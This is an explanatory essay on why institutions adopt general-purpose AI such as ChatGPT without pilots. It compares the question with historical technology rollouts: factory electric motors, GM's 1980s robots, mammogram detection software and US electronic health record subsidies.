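# Why Schools, Hospitals and Governments Skip Pilots When They Adopt General-Purpose AI

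## What a pilot is for, and how firmly each sector held to piloting

General-purpose AI means AI systems that can do many tasks they weren't specifically built for. One example is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it. Schools, hospitals and government departments have adopted such systems since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and some have opened them to every student or employee at once. California State University, for example, bought ChatGPT for all its campuses. But the people who run such institutions usually say that a few users should try a new tool first, and that the rest should get it if it works.

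Institutions can have respectable reasons for skipping a pilot. A trial takes months, and the people outside it go without any benefit the tool provides. A licence for the whole institution may cost little more than a licence for one department. Staff may already be using the tool on their own accounts, so an official trial can look like a formality. The strength of these reasons depends on what the institution would have learned from the trial.

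### What a pilot can settle

A pilot is a limited trial whose results will determine whether, and how, an institution uses a tool more widely. In *Trying It Out*, a review of government pilots for the UK Cabinet Office, Jowell (2003) advised officials to keep the term for rigorous evaluations that finish while the policy can still change. If ministers had already fixed a policy and how to deliver it, his panel considered a pilot redundant and recommended against running one.

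Jowell's panel separated impact pilots, which measure what a policy does to people, from process pilots, which show how best to deliver it. An impact pilot needs a comparison group of similar people not covered by the policy, to show whether any improvement would have happened anyway. Many pilots do both jobs. When the British government wanted more teenagers from poor families to stay in education, it tried several versions of a cash allowance in selected areas and compared the results with areas that had none. The allowance kept more teenagers in education, paying the student worked better than paying the parent, and the versions that covered transport costs failed. Officials would have struggled to predict the last two findings without a pilot.

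A pilot also shows whether something that worked in one place will work in another. After England judged its trials of court orders for drug treatment a success, Scotland ran its own and found that some areas lacked suitable treatment facilities. A pilot can end in a decision to do something else. A benefit for low-paid workers without children was tested for several years in eight areas, where few eligible people claimed it, and a new government then preferred other measures.

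Pilots can also mislead. Researchers told Jowell's panel about trials so short that their results suggested policies would fail when they later succeeded. A small trial can also easily miss a rare fault.

In a staged rollout, an institution gives a tool to one group after another and can stop between groups. The British government hurriedly began its New Deal for Communities, a programme for poor neighbourhoods, in 29 areas, then extended it to more than 50 others using lessons from the early areas. Unlike a pilot, which needs a decision to continue, a staged rollout continues unless somebody decides to stop it.

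A demonstration can look just like a pilot from outside, but its result cannot change the decision about whether to adopt the policy. PIRU, a British policy research unit, says the purposes of so-called pilots include starting a policy early and showing other places how to carry it out. These may be worth doing, but they don't test whether the policy should go ahead. The labels do little to distinguish pilots from demonstrations, and one minister told Jowell's panel that officials had offered him a choice of names for a trial, all equally unsuitable.

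Skipping a pilot means committing to full access before the results of any limited trial are known. An institution that signs the full contract while its trial is still running has skipped the pilot, and so has one that ran only a demonstration. In one borderline case, the Scottish Executive began a national rollout of its drug treatment orders on the basis of encouraging interim findings, partly under pressure from parliament.

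### Medicine: strict for drugs, loose for software

Some sectors have an incremental adoption norm, an expectation that use grows only as evidence comes in. Medicine has the strictest, which developed in response to drug disasters. According to Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, an American company in 1937 sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, without testing it on animals or people. The solvent was poisonous and killed more than 100 people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", which implied alcohol, and the product contained none. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before sale, though a company that heard nothing within 60 days could start selling the drug. After another drug disaster in 1961, Congress also required substantial evidence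 that a drug works.

An earlier case in Junod's history shows why regulators came to want controlled trials and distrust testimonials. In the 1930s the maker of Banbar, a worthless "cure" for diabetes, defended it in court with letters from grateful users. Government officials matched some of the letters to death certificates that listed diabetes as the cause of the writers' deaths. The maker still won, because the law then required proof that he had meant to defraud.

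Few fields follow the norm of piloting as closely as drug development. Under the current US rule in the eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, a new drug generally goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people and looks mainly at side effects and what the body does with the drug. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works, in no more than several hundred patients, and Phase 3 expands testing to between several hundred and several thousand. The phases may overlap, but each normally builds on evidence from the one before.

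Devices face lighter demands. Many reach the US market because the maker has shown that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. Much hospital software is not reviewed as a device at all. According to an FDA report, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took administrative software and electronic patient records, among other functions, out of the legal definition of a device. *Are Electronic Health Records Medical Devices* lists the conditions for exempting records: health professionals must create or handle them, the software must be part of a certified system, and its purpose must not be to interpret or analyse the records.

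That last condition matters for AI because language models can interpret records. In January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA also relaxed its enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency did so without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of that size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI.

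A doctor can prescribe a drug that thousands of people took in trials and record the prescription in software that the law didn't require to go through a comparable trial. The hospital largely decides whether anyone pilots the software.

### Education: a borrowed standard with little force

Education Week (2002) reported that a U.S. Department of Education official had held up medicine's reliance on research as the example for education to follow, and the department was planning a What Works Clearinghouse to judge the evidence for products, including computer software. The current law, the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, sorts evidence into four tiers, which the department's *Using Evidence to Strengthen Education Investments* (2023) explains. "Strong" evidence requires at least one well-designed experiment. "Moderate" evidence can come from a study that compares similar groups without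 random assignment, and "promising" evidence can come from a correlation with statistical controls. For the lowest tier, a school needs only a research-based reason to expect a benefit and ongoing efforts to examine the effects.

*Two Cheers for Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, notes that by one count the Act refers to evidence 58 times. It finds that the Act requires evidence only in school districts' plans for involving parents and in improvement plans for schools with poor results. According to the California Department of Education's *Evidence-Based Interventions Under the ESSA*, programmes funded with school improvement money must meet one of the top three tiers of evidence, while other programmes under the main parts of the Act can rely on any of the four.

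Even read strictly, the tiers do not require a pilot. A district can meet the top three with a study done elsewhere by others. The lowest tier comes closest to requiring a local trial, but a district can start examining the tool's effects after every pupil has it.

Buyers and sellers of education technology also seem to have felt little pressure to seek evidence that it works. UNESCO's *Technology in education* (2023) reports that 7% of education-technology companies in the United Kingdom had run randomised controlled trials, which assign people to a treatment or comparison group by chance, and 12% had used outside certification. In a survey of teachers and administrators in 17 US states, 11% had asked for peer-reviewed evidence before adopting a product. The UK and US figures don't describe two sides of one market, but all are low. UNESCO adds that much of the evidence comes from companies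 with something to sell, and that products change every 36 months on average, which leaves evaluators little time.

A later count by the company Instructure and the nonprofit InnovateEDU, covering the 150 tools that American schools used most in late 2025, also found little evidence behind them. According to Government Technology's *Study Finds Most Common Ed-Tech Tools Not Backed by Evidence*, 40% of the tools made for education had evidence at some tier, nearly half of them only at the lowest. Among general consumer tools used in classrooms, the figure was 2%. Instructure sells education technology, so this contrast in favour of specialist products should be treated with some caution. Still, a chatbot made for the general public starts out in the consumer group.

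### Public policy: good advice, unevenly followed

Governments have piloted policies often, and mostly by choice. Jowell's panel found well over 100 trials in Britain that were still running or had finished in the previous five years. One department said it piloted policies routinely, while two reported no pilots. The panel wanted every proposal to ministers to include a discussion of how the policy might be piloted, but the officials it interviewed knew of no principles for deciding whether to pilot. The norm was stronger in the United States, where evaluators of social programmes had used random assignment for some 30 years and individual states could try out a policy without promising to extend it nationwide. In Britain, many policies began as election promises, and ministers had staked their reputations on them before any trial could start.

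Everyone the panel interviewed supported piloting in principle, but their reasons for not doing it were practical. Timetables were too short, and once ministers had announced a policy with fanfare, it was hard to delay or change. One minister also raised fairness, pointing out that a pilot gives some deprived areas a benefit and withholds it from others. During the trial of the allowance for teenagers, members of parliament from neighbouring constituencies pressed hard to have it in theirs.

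The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* cites a European Commission collection of nearly 1,500 public-sector uses of AI, of which 58% were still in planning, piloting or development. This suggests that governments are not rushing to adopt AI. The OECD approves of starting small but treats the shortage of larger deployments as a problem for governments to fix. The figure is limited evidence about chatbots, because the OECD finds that governments still lean towards older kinds of AI. Nor does running many pilots mean that governments base decisions on the results. In 2025 a British parliamentary committee found that the government had no systematic way of bringing together what it had learned from its pilots.

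### Why a tool without a fixed task is harder to pilot

All of these procedures work best when a product has one purpose. A drug is meant to treat a particular condition, and a reading program is meant to improve reading. Economists use the term general-purpose technology, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined in 1995, for something that isn't limited to one purpose. Many sectors use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further invention in the sectors that adopt it. The electric motor is a standard example.

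Generative AI seems to be general-purpose. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and academics working for the company, examined how organisations use ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large employers. Six months after adoption, workers were using it for writing, communication, research, planning, data analysis, legal work and finance, and no single workflow dominated. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but the task data come from about 8.7 million messages rather than from workers' recollections in surveys.

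General-purpose AI is hard to pilot for several reasons. There is no obvious outcome to measure, and a trial that measures one will miss the rest. Jowell's panel noted that randomised trials can rarely test more than a few variants of a policy at once. People also find new uses after they get access, so a short trial records what beginners do. Among firms that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025, the volume of text it generated rose nearly fourfold in the following nine months. The product also changes during the trial. Finally, it is hard to stop a comparison group from using AI when its members can open a chatbot on their own phones.

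Scarcity once made trials easier to justify, but it is missing here as well. In Junod's account, British researchers after the Second World War could justify giving the antibiotic streptomycin to a random selection of tuberculosis patients because the country could not afford enough for everyone. An institution with a licence for all its staff cannot give that reason for leaving some of them out.

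Institutions can still run pilots. They can test one important task, give a random half of their staff access and see what changes overall, or simply find out what support and supervision cost. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, the sociologist Everett Rogers used the word trialability for the degree to which people can experiment with an innovation on a limited basis, and argued that innovations people can try this way generally spread faster. Chatbots are unusually easy to try, since anyone can do so in a minute, but an individual learns much more from an hour of pleasant use than a hospital does.

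### Three explanations and what each would lead us to expect

According to the capability explanation, institutions skip pilots because a tool with so many uses offers nothing definite to test, and because many of their people already use it. If that is right, institutions would still pilot narrow tools, and a hospital would pilot a general model bought for one defined job, such as writing up consultations. If institutions repeatedly skipped pilots for single-purpose products, that would count against the explanation.

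Vendor pressure means the prices, bundles, default settings and partnership offers that sellers use to speed up adoption. *The Most Popular Ed-Tech Products Don't Meet Research Standards* (Langreo, 2023) notes that many companies gave schools their products for free when the pandemic began, and *Two Cheers for Evidence* cites research finding that ease of use and good marketing often determine what schools adopt. If vendor pressure is the main reason institutions skip pilots, the technology's breadth should matter little. Institutions should tend to skip pilots when sellers offer free periods or expiring discounts, or turn on new features by default in software the institutions already own. Institutions that build their own tools should pilot more often, since no seller is hurrying them.

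Another possible explanation is policy framing, the way governments or leaders present adoption, for example as a race, a right or a deadline. Jowell described this from interviews long before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If framing is the cause, institutions would skip pilots wherever a leader has promised full access by a certain date, whether the tool is narrow or broad and whether or not the vendor offered a good price. Institutions offered the same product at the same price without such a promise would still run pilots.

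These expectations will often coincide, because a vendor can offer a discount on a broad tool to a government that has just declared an AI race. The informative cases are those where the expectations differ, such as a narrow tool bought under a political deadline or a broad one that nobody was promoting. Telling these cases apart requires knowing who made the decision, what they tested before everyone had access, what financial pressure or deadline they faced, and who found the failures and when.

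## Earlier automation: electric motors, factory robots and computer-read mammograms

Factories took about forty years to replace steam engines and water wheels with electric motors. In the 1980s, General Motors (GM) tried to automate whole car plants in a few years. From 1998, American radiology practices bought software to help them read mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer, before anyone had measured its effect across ordinary practice. Robots and mammogram software have much narrower uses than a chatbot, so these cases can be used to test the capability explanation.

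### Electric motors, 1880s to 1920s

In a typical nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and pulleys and leather belts carried the motion to the looms or lathes. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, a broken shaft could stop a whole room, and the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order the work required.

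Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Owners initially replaced only the steam engine and kept every shaft and belt. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. Printers and clothing makers switched early because they needed cleanliness and a steady speed. Steam was usually still cheaper in plants that used a lot of power.

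During the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric did this with 43 motors in its own works at Schenectady, New York, before it sold a similar system to a new cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, whose owners chose its bid although it was the most expensive. The last step was to give each machine its own motor, but most engineers of the 1890s advised against that for all but the largest machines. Machines in a group rarely needed full power at the same moment, so separate motors often needed five to seven times the total capacity of a shared one. By 1904 most observers expected individual motors to take over for large tools, but the shared system still had defenders in 1926.

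Owners learned things from using electric motors that they could not easily have predicted. Sellers had promised lower coal bills, but fuel or purchased electricity for the machines made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so even a large saving mattered little. The bigger gains came from rearranging the factory. Without shafts overhead, owners could place machines in the order of the work and run cranes anywhere in the building. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports of 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, and satisfied customers may have been more eager to speak at engineering meetings. Still, an owner who had tested one motor in 1890 and looked only at coal consumption would have missed most of the benefits of electricity.

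The economist Paul David made this slow progress famous in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, written when economists were puzzled by how little computers had done for productivity. Thomas Edison's company opened its first central generating stations in 1881. At the end of that decade, electric motors still made up well under 0.5% of the mechanical power capacity in American manufacturing. The share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and it did not pass half until about 1920. Manufacturing productivity then grew unusually fast through the 1920s, some forty years after Edison's stations opened.

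According to David, owners already had factories built around shafts, and scrapping them while they still ran was unprofitable. Many electrified when they built a new plant or replaced worn-out equipment, and engineers and managers worked out better layouts as they went. David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, link the productivity surge of the 1920s to reorganising factories around electric power. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute uses David's history to argue that AI will also spread over decades.

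David worked mainly from national totals, while Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, used state reports on individual factories in North Carolina. Between 1905 and 1926, the share of cotton mills there that used electricity rose from 5% to 83%, and factories that electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those that did not. Damron followed the same mills over time, which keeps lasting differences between well-run and badly run mills from distorting the comparison, but a mill could still have bought motors just as its prospects were improving.

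If electrification was so profitable, caution about an unproved technology is unlikely to explain the whole delay. Damron found that water-powered factories were less likely to switch than steam-powered ones, which he attributes to the money their owners had already invested in water power. Partnerships and individual owners lagged behind corporations, probably because they found it harder to raise the money. A nearby hydroelectric plant made a factory more likely to electrify, but only within about 30 kilometres. Some owners who waited may have been weighing the evidence, but others could not afford the motors or get electricity, and so lost years of higher output.

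Power companies tried to hurry factory owners into using motors. The Edison company encouraged motors because factories would buy power by day, when demand for lighting was low. From 1905 the Southern Power Company invested in cotton mills and marketed its electricity to them. But each owner decided for himself, and he could start with a single motor and stop there if it disappointed him.

### General Motors' robots, 1980s

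GM lost $763 million in 1980, only the second annual loss in its 72-year history. According to Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*, its chief executive, Roger Smith, returned from visiting a Toyota factory convinced that GM had to automate to compete. In 1982 the company announced a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, where 4,000 robots would run production. Car makers had usually added new technology to working factories one machine or department at a time, according to Against the Current's *Inside the New Automation*. Top managers now wanted computers to link every stage, from raw materials to finished cars.

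The cost of the robots is hard to separate from GM's other spending. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) gives a total of more than $45 billion for 1980 to 1985, but this includes the companies that GM acquired. The Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution* says that most of a nearly $45 billion strategy went on factory automation. Yet it also quotes GM's finance chief, F. Alan Smith, who in 1986 used the $45 billion figure for all the company's spending on its car business since 1980. Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* (2016) gives twice that sum, over two decades. According to Assembly Magazine, GM's building programme in the 1980s included new plants in seven American towns, so a good part of any of these totals must have gone on ordinary construction.

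The Detroit-Hamtramck plant, which opened in 1985 to build luxury cars, became the best-known failure. The Los Angeles Times' *Poletown Becomes Just a Memory* (1985) reported that the city of Detroit had bought 1,500 homes, businesses and churches to clear the site and had moved 3,400 people, some of whom fought the project in court. One city council member thought the land could cost $200 million. The city wanted the jobs, and GM needed the plant to replace an old Cadillac factory. It was to have 260 robots and make 60 cars an hour. The University of Texas at Austin's *GM's Plants* also mentions 50 automated guided vehicles, which are driverless carts that move materials around a factory.

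IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (2005) relays what the car-industry analyst Maryann Keller saw there: robots that should have painted cars sprayed each other, lines stood still for hours while technicians corrected software, and computers sent instructions that put body parts on the wrong cars. The University of Texas at Austin account, which draws on press reports, mentions robots that smashed cars and monitoring equipment that produced more data than workers had time to read. Such stories are often exaggerated in retelling, but reporting from the time supports the general picture. In late 1986 The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reported that two of GM's newest assembly plants, in Detroit and its suburbs, needed more workers and were less productive than many of its American rivals' older factories. Smith admitted to the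 newspaper that the software had been a problem.

Larry Tibbitts, the plant manager at Hamtramck, recalled that simply removing the unproved and misapplied technology improved production. GM had been finding out which equipment worked by running it in a plant meant to build cars for sale.

GM was also running a much cheaper experiment with Toyota. From 1984 the two companies jointly ran a plant in Fremont, California, under the name New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI). GM had closed the plant two years earlier, when it was among the company's least productive. More than 20% of the workers had often been absent without excuse, and the backlog of formal grievances had passed 1,000. Toyota agreed to rehire the union's entire leadership, and when production began, 99% of the assembly workers had worked at the old plant. They used fairly simple equipment and Toyota's way of running a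 factory, in which workers learn several jobs and can stop the line when they see a fault, and they matched the productivity and quality of Toyota's plants in Japan. By late 1986 NUMMI was the best of GM's American plants on both measures.

NUMMI and Hamtramck are not directly comparable, because NUMMI built a small car based on an existing Toyota, while Hamtramck built luxury models. But the change at Fremont is informative, since the management changed while the building and most of the workforce stayed the same. If GM's problem was the cost of labour, as Smith had defined it, NUMMI should have done badly.

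GM set up the NUMMI venture to learn from Toyota, and it could have served as a pilot if GM had held back its spending on automation until it had results. The lessons GM did try to draw were odd. Jeffrey Liker, a consultant to GM whom Helper and Henderson quote, said that a vice president ordered one manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make a GM plant look the same. Helper and Henderson estimate that GM took more than two decades to adopt Toyota's practices consistently.

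No government required any of this, and GM needed little encouragement from salesmen. Smith believed that robots could replace expensive workers, and he warned the union that every extra dollar in wages made a thousand more robots look practical. GM also had the money to buy them. Tuck School of Business puts its spending on new technology and automation at $6 billion in 1983, $9 billion in 1984 and $10 billion in 1985. The company paid its suppliers over several years, so the directors had repeated chances to stop, but they kept approving Smith's plans. GM's own executives held almost a quarter of the board's seats in 1982 and as many as 41% by 1986, and three in five of the outside directors owned fewer than 1,000 shares. A case study about executives who fail may overstate the role of Smith's enthusiasm. Japanese competition was a real threat, and business magazines were giving him awards.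 Still, nobody who could have stopped the programme had much reason to ask for a trial.

GM's internal reports showed fairly early that automation was not reducing the Japanese cost advantage, which had not changed by 1985 after four years of heavy spending. In 1986 the finance chief pointed out that the $34.7 billion GM planned to spend over the next four years could have bought both Toyota and Nissan.

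By then GM was short of cash and had begun to scale back its plans. It had intended to build its next family cars on guided vehicles that moved between separate workstations, but it went back to a conventional assembly line when the new system threatened to delay the cars. It also cut the planned starting output of Saturn, its new small-car company, from 500,000 cars a year to 200,000. "You can't start it out with a big-bang approach," Saturn's president told The Christian Science Monitor. In 1989, four years after opening, the Hamtramck plant set aside an area where workers could evaluate new designs early, and their first look at two new Cadillacs led to almost 300 modifications.

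### Computer-aided detection in mammography, 1998 to 2015

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer look at mammograms, nearly all from healthy women, and decide which women to call back for more tests. Computer-aided detection software scans the same images and marks suspicious spots. The radiologist should first read the images unaided, then look at the marks and decide whether to change the initial assessment.

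In 1998 the FDA approved ImageChecker, the first computer system for marking possible cancers on mammograms. Much of the early evidence came from running the software on old mammograms of women who turned out to have cancer, where it often marked tumours that radiologists had missed. This was good evidence that the software could find cancers, but much weaker evidence of how busy radiologists would respond to its marks in routine screening, where almost every mark is a false alarm.

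Practices soon had a financial reason to buy the software. Congress passed a law in 2000 that provided for extra payment from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, and Medicare raised the payment in 2002. Practices earned the fee by using the software, whether or not their readings improved. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

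*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covers 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002. Seven of them adopted computer-aided detection software during that time, so the researchers could compare those seven before and after the change, as well as screening with and without the software across all 43. The study included 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women, of whom 2,351 were diagnosed with cancer within a year of screening.

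After the seven facilities adopted the software, radiologists correctly cleared 87.2% of women without cancer, down from 90.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. They caught 84.0% of cancers, up from 80.4%, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. They found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before the change and 4.20 after it. Across all 43 facilities, overall accuracy was lower with the software than without it.

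Seven facilities is a small number, and their radiologists may still have been getting used to the software's marks. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015) had later data and far more users. It compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it, from 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. They correctly cleared 91.6% of cancer-free women with it and 91.4% without it, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened either way.

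Neither study assigned the software at random, so differences between practices or patients could have hidden a small benefit. But Lehman and colleagues also looked separately at radiologists who had worked both with and without the software, and found that they caught a smaller proportion of cancers with it. That makes a hidden benefit less likely, at least for the software of that period.

The first large negative result therefore came nine years after approval, and it did not stop the spread. The 74% figure is from the following year. Lehman and colleagues published their study seven years after that, using mammograms that were at least six years old.

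A single practice could have discovered the extra false alarms within months by running a pilot. At the rates Fenton and colleagues measured, using the software on 10,000 mammograms would have led the practice to call back about 300 more healthy women and catch perhaps two more cancers, too few to distinguish from chance. Finding out whether the software saved lives required data from many practices, linked to records of who later developed cancer. Without those records, a radiologist will remember a tumour that the software marked but never know whether they would have found it without the mark.

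### Why the motor buyers had time to learn

Mammogram software also spread one practice at a time and took about a decade to reach most Medicare patients, so speed explains only part of the difference. Whether later adopters could learn from earlier ones mattered more. A factory owner in 1905 could read about other owners' experience in engineering journals. He could also try a motor on one shaft and judge it by his own factory's output, losing only the price of the motor if it failed.

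One chief executive and an agreeable board made the decisions for every GM plant. No plant had a separate, more sceptical owner who could hold back after seeing the poor results at Hamtramck, and the company kept spending despite those results.

The radiology practices were as independent of one another as the factory owners had been, but this helped them little because the results worth sharing were in cancer registries that no practice could analyse alone. Medicare kept paying for the software's use in the meantime, so a practice that held off until it knew whether the software worked would have lost income.

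Much of the factory owners' patience came from old engines that still worked, a shortage of money and the distance to the nearest power station. A practice that bought mammogram software faced few such obstacles, and an institution that buys chatbot accounts faces even fewer. No rule required factory owners to run pilots, and their patience doesn't mean they were more scientific.

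## Electronic health records in the United States

In 2009 Congress again paid health providers to use software, on a far larger scale than it had for mammograms. An electronic health record holds a patient's history, test results, prescriptions and clinicians' notes, and usually lets doctors order drugs, scans and appointments on screen. Most hospitals had kept this information on paper, and nurses, pharmacists and laboratories had worked from doctors' handwritten orders. The new systems offered legible orders and automatic warnings about risky prescriptions. Vendors now also build AI note-taking and other generative tools into them.

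### Slow uptake before 2009

In 2008 a team led by Ashish Jha, a health policy researcher at Harvard, surveyed every acute-care hospital in the American Hospital Association. Harvard School of Public Health's *Study finds U.S. hospitals extremely slow to adopt electronic health records* (2009) reports that 2,952 hospitals, about 63% of those asked, replied. Only 1.5% of them had a comprehensive electronic record system, which the team defined as 24 functions working in every major clinical unit. Another 7.6% had a basic system, with ten functions in at least one unit. The published paper, *Use of electronic health records in U.S. hospitals* (2009), adds that 17% had computerized ordering of medicines.

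Among hospitals without electronic records, 73% blamed a lack of capital, 44% worried about maintenance costs, 36% cited resistance from doctors, and about a third were unsure the investment would pay off. A system could cost between $20 million and $200 million.

Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*, give two possible explanations for hospitals' reluctance to buy electronic records. The first is that hospitals pay for the systems but much of the saving from better care goes to insurers, so hospitals may buy too few even when the systems are worth having. A subsidy would correct that. The second is that hospitals may have doubted the benefits and chosen to wait while the products improved and other hospitals learned how to use them. In that case, a subsidy would pay hospitals to buy before anyone knew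 enough. The available research could support either explanation, since most studies found some benefit but several found savings that were small compared with the cost of installation.

### The trial that Congress overtook

In 2007 the health secretary told the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) to try paying doctors' practices to use electronic records. CMS runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, the insurance programme for people on low incomes. Its *Electronic Health Records Demonstration* describes a five-year trial that would begin in four areas and add eight more a year later. Practices would first earn money for using a certified system, then for reporting quality measures, and from the third year for how well they scored on those measures. More than 800 practices in the first four areas applied, and CMS randomly assigned them to receive the payments or serve as a comparison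 group.

President Obama signed the economic stimulus law on 17 February 2009, more than three months before the trial began. The law offered payments for electronic records across the whole country, so the trial could no longer help Congress decide whether to pay for them. In April CMS cancelled the trial's second phase because, according to its *EHR Phase II Rollback Announcement*, the agency would otherwise pay for the same things twice. It kept the first phase, partly because running it would help officials prepare for the much larger national programme.

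CMS ended the trial in August 2011, nearly three years early. By then 43% of the practices had been unable or unwilling to meet its requirements, and CMS expected too few to remain for firm conclusions. *Evaluation of the Electronic Health Records Demonstration* (Moreno, Overcash and Shapiro, 2012) found that the payments had greatly increased the use of electronic records. It found some evidence that using them reduced hospital stays among chronically ill patients, but none of an effect on costs or other measures of quality. Two years is a short time for a record system to affect health, so the missing effects prove little. The dropouts are more informative, because these practices had applied to take part and many still did not meet the requirements.

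This counts against the capability explanation. Electronic records have many functions, but CMS had found specific outcomes to measure and a comparison group. Congress committed the money in a recession stimulus law, before CMS had paid the trial's first practice. The goal predated the law. *Adoption Factors of the Electronic Health Record* notes that President George W. Bush had expected universal adoption by 2014.

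### How the payments worked

The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act (HITECH), part of the stimulus law, provided up to $27 billion in payments to hospitals and clinicians. To qualify, a hospital needed a certified system and had to show "meaningful use" of it. Staff had to record information such as diagnoses, allergies, current medicines and smoking status electronically. Doctors had to use software that supports clinical decisions and order medicines by computer for more than 30% of the patients taking them. Patients could ask for an electronic copy of their information. This test was stricter than the one for Medicare's mammogram fee, but it still measured how staff used the records rather than whether patients fared better.

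According to Dranove and colleagues, the calculation for hospitals started from a base of $2 million, plus $200 for each discharge from about the 1,150th to the 23,000th of the year. Medicare paid a share of that sum equal to its share of the hospital's patient days, adjusted for charity care. A hospital with 10,000 discharges a year and 40% of its patient days covered by Medicare would have a base of $3.77 million and receive about $1.5 million in its first year. Over the next three years it would receive three-quarters, half and a quarter of that amount, for a four-year total of about $3.8 million. Medicaid paid on a similar basis, generally to hospitals where it covered at least 10% of patients.

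Hospitals could start claiming from Medicare in any year from 2011 to 2015, but those that began in 2014 or later received less. From October 2014 Medicare also cut the yearly increase in the rates it paid to hospitals that did not meet the standard. The increase was cut by 25% at first, and the cut was set to rise to 75%.

The average independent hospital that had not adopted by 2008 could expect about $5.3 million in subsidies, while a typical system cost at least $10 million. The subsidies covered a good part of the cost, and the hospital had to pay the rest. But the payment schedule made waiting expensive, so a hospital that wanted to see how its neighbours fared before buying had only a few years to do so.

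### Two estimates of the effect

*Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* reports that, by one common measure, the share of non-federal hospitals with electronic records rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 83.8% in 2015. Some of that increase would have happened without the law, and researchers have given very different impressions of how much.

The law covered only short-term acute-care hospitals, which let Julia Adler-Milstein, then at the University of Michigan, and Jha compare eligible hospitals with ineligible ones. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* reports that they studied 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015. Adoption among eligible hospitals grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and by 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among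 ineligible hospitals it grew by 0.1 points a year before and 3.3 after. The growth rate therefore rose by about 8 points a year more among eligible hospitals, a difference that Adler-Milstein and Jha attributed to HITECH and that amounts to roughly 40 points over five years.

This method assumes that, without the payments, adoption would have sped up by the same amount in both groups. That is a strong assumption, because eligible hospitals were already adopting electronic records much faster than the other group before the payments began. New technologies often spread slowly at first and then quickly, so an acceleration that would have happened anyway would look like an effect of the law.

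Dranove and colleagues compared hospitals that all qualified for payments but stood to gain different amounts. They studied independent hospitals, because a chain may decide for all its members. They calculated each hospital's expected payment as a share of its running costs, using patient data from 2006 to 2008 so that hospitals could not have changed their figures to earn more. Before 2009, the influence of the future payment's size on adoption did not grow. Afterwards, a payment worth 1% of running costs raised a hospital's chance of adopting in a given year by about 12%. From this they estimated that 77% of independent hospitals had adopted by 2011, compared with 67% if the law had not passed. They projected that without the law the share would have reached 77% by 2013.

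They also calculated that each extra adoption cost about $48 million. Hospitals that already had electronic records could claim the money too, and adopters received an average of $6.2 million each. About 77 of every 100 hospitals had adopted, but only 10 of those did so because of the law.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the two teams counted. Dranove and colleagues treated a hospital as an adopter from the year it signed a contract for at least one of two advanced functions, order entry or doctors' notes. By that definition, 48% of independent hospitals had adopted in 2008, when Jha's survey found what it defined as basic or comprehensive records in only about 9% of hospitals. A law can do little to persuade hospitals that have already signed, though it can do a great deal to get them to finish installing their systems. The studies also cover different periods, and 2011 was only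 the first year of payments. Comparing hospitals that all expected money also misses any pressure that affected them equally, such as a general belief that paper records were becoming obsolete. The contract-based estimate probably understates the law's effect by 2015, and the comparison with ineligible hospitals probably overstates it.

Adler-Milstein thought the spending might not feel worthwhile in 2017 but would look so after a decade of improvements. Dranove and colleagues doubted that it was worth paying for hospitals to use the systems two years earlier while they were still learning how to get good results from them. Their doubt is reasonable even if the law had a larger effect than they estimated, because the hospitals it hurried were largely those that had been unconvinced or short of money.

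### What researchers found in hospitals

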